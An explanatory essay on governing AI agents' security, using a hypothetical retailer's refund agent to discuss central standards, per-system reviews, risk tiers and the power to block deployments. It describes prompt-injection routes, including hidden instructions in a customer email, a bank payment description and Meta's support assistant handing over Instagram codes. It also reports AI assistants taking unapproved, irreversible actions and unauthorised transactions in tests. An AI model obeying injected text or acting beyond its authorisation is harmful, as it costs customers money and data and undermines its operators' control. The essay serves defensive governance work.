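# AI security governance: central standards, per-system review and the power to block deployments

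## What a security function decides about an AI system

An organisation that uses AI has to decide what data each system may reach, what it may do without a person's approval, and whether it is safe enough to switch on. Much of this work falls to the security function, which protects the organisation's systems and data from attack and misuse and is usually led by a chief information security officer (CISO). Security functions made the same kinds of decisions about ordinary software long before language models, using written rules, design reviews, tests and sign-offs. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six government cyber security agencies from five countries advise organisations to manage AI within these existing processes rather than treat it as a separate discipline. They argue that AI systems run on software, hardware and networks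 like other IT, so the established principles still apply. The principles mostly do apply, though a few of the assumptions behind the older processes don't hold for language models.

### The refund agent and the people around it

Suppose a product team at an online retailer builds an AI agent to automate part of its customer service. An AI agent is a system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools. This one reads customers' emails, looks up their accounts, issues refunds and replies. When a customer complains that a kettle arrived broken, the agent finds the order, checks the date, refunds £35 and apologises, all without an employee seeing the exchange.

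The product team built the agent and keeps it running. The security function knows how attackers work and sees systems across the whole company, but it does not run customer service or answer for its refunds. The risk owner is the person who answers for the consequences of running a system, here most likely the head of customer service. A risk owner can sign a risk acceptance, a recorded decision to proceed despite a known weakness.

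A company bears the risk of an AI system even if nobody inside the company is responsible for that risk. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare up to 90 days after his flight. He claimed in time, the airline refused, and a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for what its chatbot had told him.

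The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, divides the security work between the model's developer and the company that deploys it in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026). The developer trains the model to resist attack, and the deploying company handles permissions, isolation, monitoring and logs. The retailer's CISO can therefore choose which model to use but can't fix weaknesses in the model itself.

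People use the names of the CISO's instruments loosely, and the differences matter:

- A policy sets out an intention and assigns responsibility. "Every AI system that handles customers' money has a named risk owner" is a policy.
- A central standard is a written, testable requirement that applies to every system of a given kind, such as "an agent may send a refund only to the card that paid".
- A per-system review is an examination of one particular system, its design, data and permissions. It ends in a decision or a list of fixes.
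- A test runs the system and records what happens. In a red-team test, people or programs attack it as an adversary would, to find how it fails.
- A deployment gate is a point before launch that a system cannot pass until a stated condition is met. The condition might be a favourable review, a test score or proof that the system meets a standard.

A review is only advisory unless it is tied to a gate that can block deployment. A gate can be an automatic check that takes seconds, with no reviewer involved.

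### What AI changes

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content a model reads, so that the model follows them. An email to the refund agent might include, in white text below a complaint, a note that the finance team has approved £400 for this order. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with "parameterised queries", which make it impossible for the database to treat the typed text as a command. David C sees no equivalent for language models, because the retailer's instructions and the customer's email reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy",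 meaning that someone with fewer privileges can get it to misuse its own. He advises security teams and risk owners to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution, and to consider not using a language model where the system cannot tolerate that risk.

Prompt injection now succeeds much less often. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 simulated tasks. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attack generally had to trigger a specified action and leave no clue in the agent's final reply. Competitors could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real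 attackers seldom know so much, so the paper treats the rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

Newer models resist these attacks better. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which used 1,810 attacks drawn from such competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a general test and no successes in 129 browser scenarios. Because the testers chose the attacks for their strength, the 2.0% doesn't mean that one in fifty malicious emails to a retailer would succeed. The figure still matters to the retailer because an attacker can keep sending emails after the fifteenth at no expense.

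A model's score also does not carry over from one system to another. VentureBeat reported figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 model that its successors have since overtaken. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. In a system that operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. The chance that at least one attempt had succeeded by the 200th was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The supplier's numbers can help in choosing between models, but they don't establish whether the refund agent is safe.

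An agent's permissions determine how much damage a successful attack can do. David C reasons that when an attacker controls the model's output, the worst case is whatever that attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. He passes on a design rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The retailer would not give a stranger the refund tool, so a model reading a stranger's email should not have unchecked use of it. The Frontier Model Forum describes a related idea, the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally, and reports a proposal that no agent should combine all three. The refund agent combines all three and can also move money.

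An AI system can cause harm without being attacked. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved that step and the assistant could not undo it. OpenAI tested for similar behaviour in workplace tasks that were designed to be tricky. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases, and in 7.4% when it had a written policy on when to stop and ask the user. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 6.8% without the policy and 4.3% with it. On this measure, giving the older model a written policy reduced unauthorised transactions about as much as switching to the newer model did.

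The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also note that an agent can act differently each time it gets the same prompt, because models pick their words partly at random and the surrounding context shifts. Passing one trial therefore doesn't show that the agent will pass the next. Even if it passes 129 out of 129 trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the trials are independent draws from the same population. Real attackers don't choose their attacks at random, which weakens the inference further.

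The system can change after someone has approved it. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, and may differ from those it published at the time. A model's behaviour can therefore change under the same name, even if the retailer's team changes no code. Permissions can also become outdated. The six agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent whose owners gave it broad access and checked that access only at the start. Other agents came to trust its output, and an intruder who compromised one minor tool gained the power to approve payments. The agencies recommend, among other measures, evaluating agents continuously and when their model, tools or access change.

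### Ways to attack the refund agent

The customer's email is the obvious route for an attack. It can contain hidden instructions or an open lie ("your manager already agreed to this"), and for this agent there is no clear boundary between the two. The attacker may want money, or another customer's address and order history in the reply.

The account record is a less obvious route. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe sending a customer of the online bank Bunq €0.02 with instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it read the description, and the attacker could then use the assistant to deliver a convincing phishing message. Their company sells protection against such attacks, so the case is also advertising, but the mechanism is the one David C explains.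 The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that the firm Capsule Security found ways to extract corporate data through public web forms from agents on Microsoft's and Salesforce's platforms. Both companies have issued patches. At the retailer, an attacker could put instructions in a delivery note or a name field.

An attacker might also bypass the model. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an intruder compromises a third-party scheduling component attached to a support-ticket agent. The agent relies on permissions it stored at start-up, and the intruder moves from there to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

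The closest real case involved hardly any trickery. From about 17 April 2026 until early June, attackers asked Meta's AI support assistant to send Instagram verification codes to their own email addresses, and it did. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reported that Meta had notified at least 20,225 people. Meta maintained in its breach notice that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a separate piece of code that failed to check that the address belonged to the account. The programmer Willison (2026) thought the episode barely counted as prompt injection and that the mistake was giving a support bot the power to hand over accounts at all. Both explanations can be true, and under either one, a test of how well the model resists hidden instructions could have missed the flaw. A rule requiring address verification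 would have covered it, provided somebody checked the code against the rule.

### Three questions that people run together

Disputes about how to govern a system like the refund agent often mix up what a decision covers, who makes it and whether a refusal is binding. A decision can cover a whole class of systems or a single system, and either the security function or the team that builds the system can make it. These two choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

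| | The security function decides | The team that builds decides |
|---|---|---|
| **A class of systems** | The CISO's staff set a refund ceiling for every agent that can pay out money. | The customer-service division, which builds several agents, requires each of them to log every tool call. |
| **One system** | Security reviewers examine the refund agent and decide how much account data it may see. | The refund agent's own team works through the likely attacks and decides that it is ready. |

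"Central standards" describes only the top-left cell. A company can centralise its decisions without having standards, if the CISO's staff judge every AI launch on its merits and have no written rules. A division can also write strict standards for its own agents without involving the centre.

The labels organisations give themselves hide some of this. TechTarget's *CISO's guide to centralized vs. federated security models* contrasts a centralised model, where one security organisation holds the authority, tools and policies, with a federated one, where business units choose their own tools and controls but a central body still supplies the standards. One person may set the refund ceiling while another judges whether the refund agent respects it, so it is more useful to ask who makes each decision than to classify the company as a whole.

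The table leaves open whether a negative answer is binding. The six agencies' guidance covers a very broad class of systems, but nobody is obliged to follow it. Likewise, a product team may not read a reviewer's report on its system until after launch. By contrast, OpenAI says it required GPT-6 Astra to go through blocking alignment evaluations before internal use, and paused workloads that did not meet its safeguards until they complied. Whoever can do this has blocking authority, the recognised power to stop a launch or withdraw a system already running.

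Even a binding refusal usually allows exceptions. A waiver is permission not to meet a standard, normally with an expiry date, and a risk acceptance lets the risk owner proceed despite a known weakness. So it matters who can grant these exceptions and whether they are recorded. People who agree about everything else can still disagree about whether the security function itself should hold a veto.

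### What someone must decide before launch

For the refund agent, the first decision is whether it should be an agent at all. The six agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and a system that reads account records and pays out money does not obviously qualify. The retailer could have the agent draft refunds for an employee to send. If it wants the agent to act alone, someone has to answer the following:

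1. Which records can it open? The safest answer is the sender's own account, after ordinary code outside the model has confirmed who the sender is.
2. How much can it pay, and to whom? A ceiling in the payment software holds even when an attacker has fooled the model, whereas a ceiling written into the prompt may not. The retailer could also build the limit into a shared platform as a secure default, a protective setting that is on unless someone deliberately turns it off.
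3. Which refunds wait for a person? The Frontier Model Forum favours confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but worries that people who click through a stream of requests provide only the illusion of oversight.
4. What evidence is enough? Somebody must choose the attacks, the number of attempts and the failure rate that the retailer will tolerate, preferably before seeing the results.
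5. Who signs for the risk that remains?
6. Which changes reopen the decision? A new model version, a new tool and a new source of text are all candidates.
7. Who can switch the agent off, and how will they know that they should? Meta disabled its assistant and removed the faulty code path only after the attacks had run for about seven weeks.

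## Central standards that apply to every system

With central standards, the CISO settles some of those seven questions once for every agent of the same kind, so the retailer doesn't have to settle them from scratch each time a team builds one. Product teams also know the rules before they start. This works only if the rules are specific enough to tell whether an agent has broken them.

### From a policy to evidence

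"Agents must be secure" is not specific enough. Two careful people could examine the refund agent, disagree about whether it complies, and have no way to settle the matter. To reach a rule that a test can pass or fail, the retailer works through four stages:

1. In the policy, the CISO replaces the word "secure" with a harm to prevent: no agent may pay money to someone who isn't owed it. The policy also makes the head of customer service responsible for refunds.
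2. In the standard, the CISO's staff replace "owed" with facts that software can look up. An agent may send a refund only to the card that paid for the order. Refunds on an order may not add up to more than its price. A refund above £100 waits for an employee's approval. Software outside the model must enforce all three rules.
3. The control is the mechanism that enforces them, here some code in the payment service. When the agent requests a refund, the code looks up the card and the price, adds any earlier refunds, and refuses or holds a request that breaks a rule. A malicious email may fool the model into asking, but the payment service never reads the email.
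4. The evidence shows that the control works. A test program requests a refund to a different card, £36 on a £35 kettle, and £101 on a £150 order without approval. It also requests a legitimate £35 refund, since a service that refused everything would pass the other checks. The program runs whenever somebody changes the agent or the payment service, and one wrong result is a failure.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also distinguishes a mechanism from the grounds for trusting it. NIST calls the strength of the mechanism "functionality" and the confidence in it "assurance". A company can easily document a control without having any assurance that it works. For example, Meta's support assistant lacked a check, which a test requesting a verification code for a stranger's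 address would have exposed.

Software outside the model can't enforce some rules. A payment service, for example, can't stop the agent from describing a refund policy that the retailer doesn't have, as Air Canada's chatbot did with bereavement fares. For these rules, the standard has to set a maximum failure rate, perhaps two false promises in 1,000 test conversations, using a test set that the security function renews each quarter. A pass is weaker evidence than it is for a rule enforced in software, because it covers only the conversations in the set. It therefore makes sense to enforce as much as possible in ordinary software and use failure rates for the rest.

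### Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard

A retailer with five agents might fit its standard on two pages, but few detailed rules would suit everything Microsoft makes, because it develops models, runs platforms on which customers build agents, and sells finished applications such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft wrote the first version of its Responsible AI Standard in 2019 and updated it in 2022. It then added requirements for generative AI in 2023 and guidance on subjects such as persistent memory and computer-using agents in 2024 and 2025. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams then helped to rebuild the standard, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026).

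Microsoft's new Standard has a Developer Chapter for AI that the company builds and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter for other companies' AI applications that it uses. The Developer Chapter treats models, platform services and applications separately. Each has core requirements that always apply, and scenario requirements cover particular cases such as frontier models, agentic AI and emotionally sensitive conversations. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) explains that scenario requirements can change as capabilities and risks do. The company should therefore not have to revise the core requirements each time.

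The first core requirement for models, platform services and applications is to "know" the technology. The team works out what its system can do and how people will use it, and the result determines which further requirements apply. Under a similar scheme, the refund agent would be an application that the retailer developed, so its team would follow the core rules for applications and the scenario rules for agents. If the retailer had bought a finished refund agent, it would follow the rules for deployers. A team that thinks of its product as a chatbot, and forgets that it can call a refund tool, won't look at the rules for agents.

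The Standard covers much more than security. Its Sensitive Interactions Policy, for example, requires techniques to prevent human-like behaviour in AI systems and boundaries that help users avoid emotional entanglement with them, with stronger safeguards for young people. Microsoft aligns the Standard with its separate Security Development Lifecycle, whose recent updates cover threat modelling, agents' identities, access control, memory, logging and reliable shutdown. A CISO could use the Standard's structure for security rules alone, but someone else would then have to be responsible for the other harms.

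Microsoft has also built tools for the evidence stage. ASSERT turns written policies for an agent into repeatable tests. RAMPART does the same for red-team findings, so engineers can check for a known flaw after every change. Besides applying the Standard, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products before release in the year to June 2026. But counts of reviews and consultations measure effort. They don't measure whether the new Standard prevents more failures than the old one.

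### Baselines that anyone can borrow

Few companies need to write their central standards from scratch. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets out 13 principles, and the government wrote it partly as the basis for a standard at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI issued a technical specification that April, and Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* counted 72 "trackable" items under the 13 principles. ETSI published a full European Standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), in December. The government promised to update its Code to match ETSI's text, and the two already share their principles and most of their wording.

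Both texts cover a system's life from design to disposal. They divide most of the duties among developers (who create or adapt a system), "system operators" (who deploy it) and data custodians (who control the data it uses). The retailer builds its agent on another company's model, runs the agent itself and holds the customer records, so it probably has all three roles. In both texts, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The left-hand column of the table below paraphrases four of ETSI's requirements, and the other columns show how the retailer might apply them.

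| ETSI's requirement | A rule the retailer could write | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Grant only the permissions the system needs, and assess their risk | The agent may open only the account of the customer whose email it is answering | A test requests a second customer's account and must get a refusal |
| Test before deployment | No agent goes live until the security function has run its attack set against the complete agent | Dated results that name the model version |
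| Log system and user actions | Every tool call leaves a record of the email that led to it | An auditor picks ten refunds and traces each to its email |
| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | A new model version must pass the same attack set | Results for the old and new versions, side by side |

The retailer has to write the middle column itself, because ETSI sets no pass marks. One provision requires developers and operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks". If David C is right that prompt injection has no complete fix, no system built on a language model could meet that requirement as literally written. ETSI accepts elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls people apply.

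Neither text legally binds the retailer. The UK Code is voluntary. The catalogue entry for the Estonian edition of the ETSI standard, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists "None" under "Directives or regulations". National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards, but that duty doesn't apply to companies. Even so, a supplier may well find the standard in a customer's contract, because ETSI recommends that firms make sure their outside providers adhere to it.

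NIST is adapting its existing catalogue instead. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes an overlay as a selection of controls from the catalogue, modified for one technology, with added guidance and with values filled in where the catalogue leaves them open. NIST plans overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. In a January outline, NIST (2026) aimed to release the first draft, on predictive AI, by June and finish the series in 2027. The agent overlay comes last in the planned order. The project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only the outline and an earlier concept paper when NIST updated it on 20 October 2026. That update changed the project's name because an executive order had directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

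The outline covers eleven sample controls. NIST adds explanation to all of them and a recommended value to one, but does not reword any of the requirements. For example, NIST explains that under the existing control on least privilege, the organisation should authorise the minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines. Judging by these eleven controls, securing AI looks mostly like applying old controls to new components, which fits the six agencies' advice to manage AI within existing processes. The outline assumes that an organisation already has NIST's full set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which many retailers won't have. NIST does not require anyone to use the overlays.

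### Are standards worth having?

Central standards make reviewers' decisions more consistent. Without them, one reviewer might let an agent refund £50 unsupervised and another might allow £500. Teams can also design for a rule they know about in advance. If a reviewer first tells them a week before launch that refunds must go to the card used for payment, they may have to rebuild the system.

The time a central standard saves depends on how many systems share it. Suppose that the refund rules and their test take ten days to write and half a day to apply to each agent, while a reviewer would need two days per agent to assess the same risk from scratch. The standard then saves time if there are at least seven agents. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a retailer with two agents may do better to review each one separately. They also leave out the risk that a mistake in the standard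 will affect every agent.

A rule that suits most systems will be wrong for some. If refunds can go only to the card that paid, for example, the agent can't refund a customer who has since closed that card account. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, found a broader version of this problem when they interviewed 18 senior practitioners about AI in software engineering. One, who works on driver-assistance systems, aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. Another, at a government ministry, reported that 94% of staff used generative AI daily although the ministry was still writing its policies. The researchers concluded that the same level of governance can be healthy in one organisation and harmful in another. They hypothesise, for others to test, that a mismatch between an AI system's authority and the arrangements around it causes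 either danger or needless friction.

When a central rule doesn't fit a case, organizations usually narrow the rule, as Microsoft does with its scenario requirements, or add a provision for that case. For example, a refund rule can say that an employee handles the refund if the card account has closed. Waivers can deal with cases that nobody foresaw, but a rule that needs many waivers probably needs rewriting.

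Standards also go out of date. ETSI's standard dates only from December 2025, but none of its provisions mentions AI agents. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was urging organisations to adopt sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents. ETSI (2026) announced a follow-up report on generative AI in January, but it is unlikely to cover agents, since its listed subjects include deepfakes, misinformation, confidentiality and copyright. NIST has a similar problem. It planned to map its overlays to the 2025 edition of its taxonomy of attacks, but in November NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which focuses on attacks on agents.

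Some rules go out of date faster than others. The rule that a system gets only the permissions it needs applies to an agent as well as to a payroll system, and the payment-card rule makes sense whichever model the retailer uses. A list of known attack phrases might be out of date in a month. The retailer can keep its general rules in a document that rarely changes and put the attack set and thresholds in an annex, which the security team can update without revising the rest.

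The objection I find hardest to answer—

that an agent can meet every rule and still lose money—is easy to illustrate. A fraudster orders a kettle, receives it in perfect condition and claims that it arrived broken. The agent refunds £35 to the card that paid, and the refund satisfies all three rules.

Guardrails are the filters and constraints that keep an AI system from bad behaviour. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of NIST, argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The argument extends the reasoning behind Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which establishes that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. NIST (2026) presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring AI systems and updating their security.

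The proof shows that a successful attack exists, but not that an attacker could find it with reasonable effort. It also concerns guardrails that must recognise bad prompts in open-ended language. The payment service only has to compare two card numbers, and that check works however cleverly someone words the email. The proof is a good reason to distrust a rule such as "every agent must have an approved prompt filter", because an agent can comply and still be open to attack. It gives less reason to distrust limits on what the agent can do.

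Neither kind of rule catches the kettle fraud, because each refund looks legitimate by itself. Someone has to watch the pattern of refunds and add a rule, perhaps a monthly cap for each customer, when the existing ones miss something.

### When the standard changes

Adding the monthly cap would create a second version of the retailer's standard when several agents were already running under the first. Standards bodies manage these changes with version numbers and transition dates. ETSI, for example, issued version 1.1.1 in April 2025 and version 2.1.1 in December, and gave national bodies until the following September to adopt the new text.

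ETSI also has a citation convention that companies could copy. If a document cites a particular version of a standard, only that version applies; otherwise, the latest version applies, including any amendments. Under that convention, the obligations in a contract that cites only "EN 304 223" would change whenever ETSI revises the standard, while those in a contract that cites version 2.1.1 would stay fixed.

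None of ETSI's provisions covers systems that a company approved under an earlier edition, so the company must decide how to treat them. It could leave them alone until their next significant change. This takes little work and suits a minor rewording, but the supplier may change the model in the meantime. It could demand immediate compliance if attackers are already exploiting a flaw, though that may mean switching agents off. A deadline seems sensible for most changes. New agents might have to meet the cap from the day the retailer publishes it, and existing ones within 90 days, after which their teams would need a waiver to keep them running.

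A change to the system can reopen an approval even when the standard stays the same. ETSI recommends ("should") that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again, but it requires ("shall") a new threat assessment after a change of settings. The retailer could reasonably make both compulsory, since a new model may alter the agent's behaviour more than a new setting does.

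All of these choices depend on good records. ETSI requires an inventory of assets, and if the retailer's inventory also shows which version of the standard each agent passed, the security function can find the agents that a new rule affects. If the tests are automated, the security function can add the monthly cap to them and run them against every agent overnight to find the failures. If the evidence is a signed form, an employee has to examine each agent again.

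In January, ETSI (2026) launched a specification for automated, ongoing assessment, arguing that point-in-time audits are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. Automated checks can show which permissions the refund agent has, but a person still has to judge whether it needs them.

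## Security review of each system before launch

Judging whether the refund agent needs its permissions requires a per-system review, in which someone examines the agent, its tools and what those tools make possible together. The retailer's standard already covers the obvious ways to lose money on refunds, so the reviewer should spend most of the time on risks it doesn't cover.

### The refund agent goes through review

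The product team starts by filling in an intake form. At Microsoft, employees answer a few factual questions about a new AI feature, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. Factual questions work better here than asking the team to judge whether its own system is high-risk, because a reviewer can check the answers. For example, the reviewer can check the answer to "Can the system send money?" against the payment service. The retailer's form might also include questions about who writes the text that the agent reads, which records it opens and what it can change.

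The team then adds the agent to the company's inventory. When Microsoft deploys another company's AI application, its staff record the intended uses, operating context and known limitations in an asset registry. The retailer would also record the model version, the tools and permissions, and the risk owner, so that the entry later shows what the reviewer approved.

Next, the reviewer assigns a risk tier, which determines how much scrutiny the system receives. The refund agent is in a high tier, so it gets a full threat model, a structured account of who might attack the system, what they want and how they could get it. For agents, Microsoft has added threats such as tool misuse, permission escalation, interference between agents and "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false information in the agent's memory. The reviewer follows an email through the system, from the inbox to the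 account look-up, the payment request and the reply. At each step, the reviewer assumes an attacker controls the model and works out what that attacker could do.

Suppose that the agent has passed every test in the standard, and the reviewer still finds four problems:

| Finding | Fix | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who knows an order number can take over the customer's account record | Code sends a confirmation link to the old email address before changing it | Product team |
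| The agent can split a large refund into small ones that no employee sees | The payment service applies the £100 limit to all refunds on an order together | Authors of the standard |
| The look-up tool returns the whole customer record | A narrower tool returns only the order's date, price and refunds so far | Product team |
| Customers can claim that undamaged goods arrived broken | Nothing catches every case, so the retailer limits the loss | Head of customer service |

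The account takeover comes from two permissions that look harmless separately. The agent may open only the account whose email address matches the sender's, as the standard requires. It may also update the email address on an account when a customer quotes an order number, because people change addresses and the update reveals nothing. A stranger who reads an order number off a discarded parcel can ask the agent to change the account's email address to their own, then write from that address and ask where the customer lives. The agent still meets the standard, because the stranger's address matches the account by the second email. Attackers got into Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant in a similar way.

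A standard can't easily list such combinations in advance. Five tools make ten pairs, a sixth adds five more, and most pairs are harmless. Whether a pair is dangerous depends on details such as how this retailer identifies its customers.

The split refund exposes a flaw in the standard. The payment service holds a request for £101 on a £150 order, but it would pay £100 and then £50 without anyone's approval. Every other agent under the same standard has the same weakness, so the reviewer reports it to the people who wrote the standard as well as to the product team.

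The broad look-up tool is easy to overlook because it can't change anything. *Governing AI-Assisted Security Operations* (De La Cruz, Sahay and Al Mamun, 2026) discusses the same mistake in AI tools that write database queries for security analysts. The queries are read-only, but they can scan far too much data, run up costs and expose sensitive fields.

After the product team has made its fixes, the reviewer tries the attacks again. The agent is still vulnerable to false claims of damage, so the head of customer service signs a risk acceptance, perhaps on condition that the agent stops paying if refunds for breakages exceed £2,000 in a month.

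The retailer could also approve the agent in stages. De La Cruz and colleagues propose that a review board decide separately on a proof of concept, a "shadow mode" and production. In shadow mode, the refund agent would draft decisions on real emails while employees made the actual ones, and the retailer could compare the two. Nobody has yet tested this design in production, but a few weeks of drafts would give the reviewer information that a document can't.

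The sign-off covers the agent as the inventory describes it, so a change to the entry is a reason to review the agent again, though not always in full. For a new model version, running the attack set, as the standard already requires, may be enough. A new tool requires a new threat model because it may be unsafe in combination with an existing tool. The agent also needs a new threat model if it gets a new source of text or a higher refund ceiling, or if a second agent starts to act on its output. A change to the greeting in its replies probably needs only the automatic tests.

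### Sorting systems into tiers

Few companies can examine every AI feature this closely, and a tool that suggests subject lines for newsletters doesn't need it. Sorting systems into tiers by risk lets the security team spend its time where a failure would do the most harm. Tiering schemes range from a few questions to long scoring sheets.

Markovic (2026), in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, describes a short one from the Brazilian bank Bradesco. Rafael Cavalcanti, its chief data officer, built a classification tree with three questions:

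1. Does the use case involve personal data?
2. Does it run live or in batches?
3. Must a human stay in the loop?

Each combination of answers leads to a risk level and a set of controls. If each question has two possible answers, there are eight combinations, so a product team can find its own in a minute. The refund agent involves personal data and runs live, and a human approves only the larger refunds. The third question has no option for "sometimes", so teams need a convention for answering it. Markovic took the example from a report by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which interviewed 154 executives. It shows how one bank sorts its projects, but not whether the sorting works.

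*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) gives a much more detailed scheme for agents. The reviewer picks one of seven agent types and one of five autonomy levels, from L1, where a person directs every action, to L5, where a person can only watch. The reviewer then scores the agent from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions. The last column of the table below shows how a reviewer might score the refund agent.

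| Dimension | A score of 1 means | A score of 3 means | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | No real-time oversight | 3 |
| Decision scope | Decisions within one task | Decisions for the whole enterprise | 1 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate, independent actions | Continuous feedback loops | 1 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises only | Full power to carry out transactions | 3 |
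| System reach | One internal system | Third-party systems or several domains | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user or a small group | The whole enterprise or the public | 3 |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory | 1 |
| Reversibility | Fully reversible | Irreversible or cascading | 2 |
| Control authority | Works alone | Directs fleets of agents | 1 |
| Data sensitivity | Public or non-sensitive | Regulated or most valuable data | 2 |
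| Aggregation risk | Combines no data | Combines data across sessions or draws inferences | 1 |
| Data egress paths | Constrained outputs | External paths or several tools | 3 |

An agent goes in the high tier if it scores 3 on any dimension or has autonomy level L5. If its highest score is 2, it goes in the medium tier, and it can be in the low tier only if every score is 1. Liu and colleagues call this the "critical dimension" approach and intend it to keep low scores from hiding a serious one. Their example decision-support system averages only 1.42 but goes in the high tier because it handles regulated data. The refund agent qualifies for the high tier on four separate counts.

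ARC also averages the dimension scores and sets a threshold of 1.5 between low and medium. This threshold has no effect, because an average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one dimension scores 2 or more, and that score already rules out the low tier. A user could therefore ignore the average and use the highest score.

Low-tier agents need controls such as documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. The medium tier adds limits on behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. The high tier adds outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may also require board approval.

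Liu and colleagues tried ARC on seven made-up profiles, each typical of one agent type. Four came out as high tier, three as medium and none as low. Even a tool that only completes a programmer's lines of code was rated medium, because it remembers the session and might see confidential code. The exercise demonstrates how to use the rubric, but it can't show whether two reviewers would give the same agent the same scores, or whether high-tier agents cause more incidents. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

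The results also suggest that most agents with real tools could end up in the high tier, which would then no longer help a security team decide which to examine first. In reply to a similar objection, Liu and colleagues say that strictness will encourage better innovation in the long run, but they have no data on that. A retailer could keep the rule that one serious score is enough to put an agent in the high tier, then rank the agents in that tier by how much money or data each could lose.

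### How a system ends up in too low a tier

ARC's examples probably place one type of agent in too low a tier. Liu and colleagues describe transaction agents as ones that carry out purchases, payments and claims, yet they give the typical transaction agent a 1 for action authority, which is the score for systems that only read or advise. By the rubric's wording it should score 3, which would move it from the medium tier to the high one. They list customer-service agents that resolve tickets on their own under "autonomous agents", which fall in the high tier. The refund agent fits both descriptions, so a hurried team that copied the typical scores for its agent type could choose the transaction profile and avoid outside validation. Liu and colleagues do warn users to score the specific system and not to infer its tier from its type.

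A scheme can also omit an important question. For example, a company might run two agents overnight, one that pays suppliers' invoices and one that tags product photographs. Neither uses personal data, both run in batches, and no human checks either one. The answers to Bradesco's three questions, as Markovic reports them, are the same for both agents, although only the first can empty a bank account. The bank may catch the difference elsewhere, but a retailer that adopted the tree would need to add a question about whether an agent can move money.

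People sometimes disagree about what a category means, even when the questions are sound. In August, the US government's personnel office advised agencies that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably falls outside the category that needs more risk management, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported. Microsoft's triggers for extra review include a consequential effect on someone's life opportunities, which could well cover a system that helps decide who gets a job. The same software might therefore receive more scrutiny at a company than in a government department, even if everyone describes it accurately.

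Finally, a correct tier can become wrong as a system changes. The refund agent might have started as an assistant that drafted replies, earned a medium tier and then acquired the refund tool six months later. ARC acknowledges that its assessment is a snapshot and recommends repeating it when an agent's capabilities, tools or setting change, but this depends on someone noticing the change. It would be more reliable for the payment service to refuse requests from any agent whose inventory entry doesn't show a high-tier review. The security function can also re-score a random sample of low-tier systems to find out how often teams get the answers wrong.

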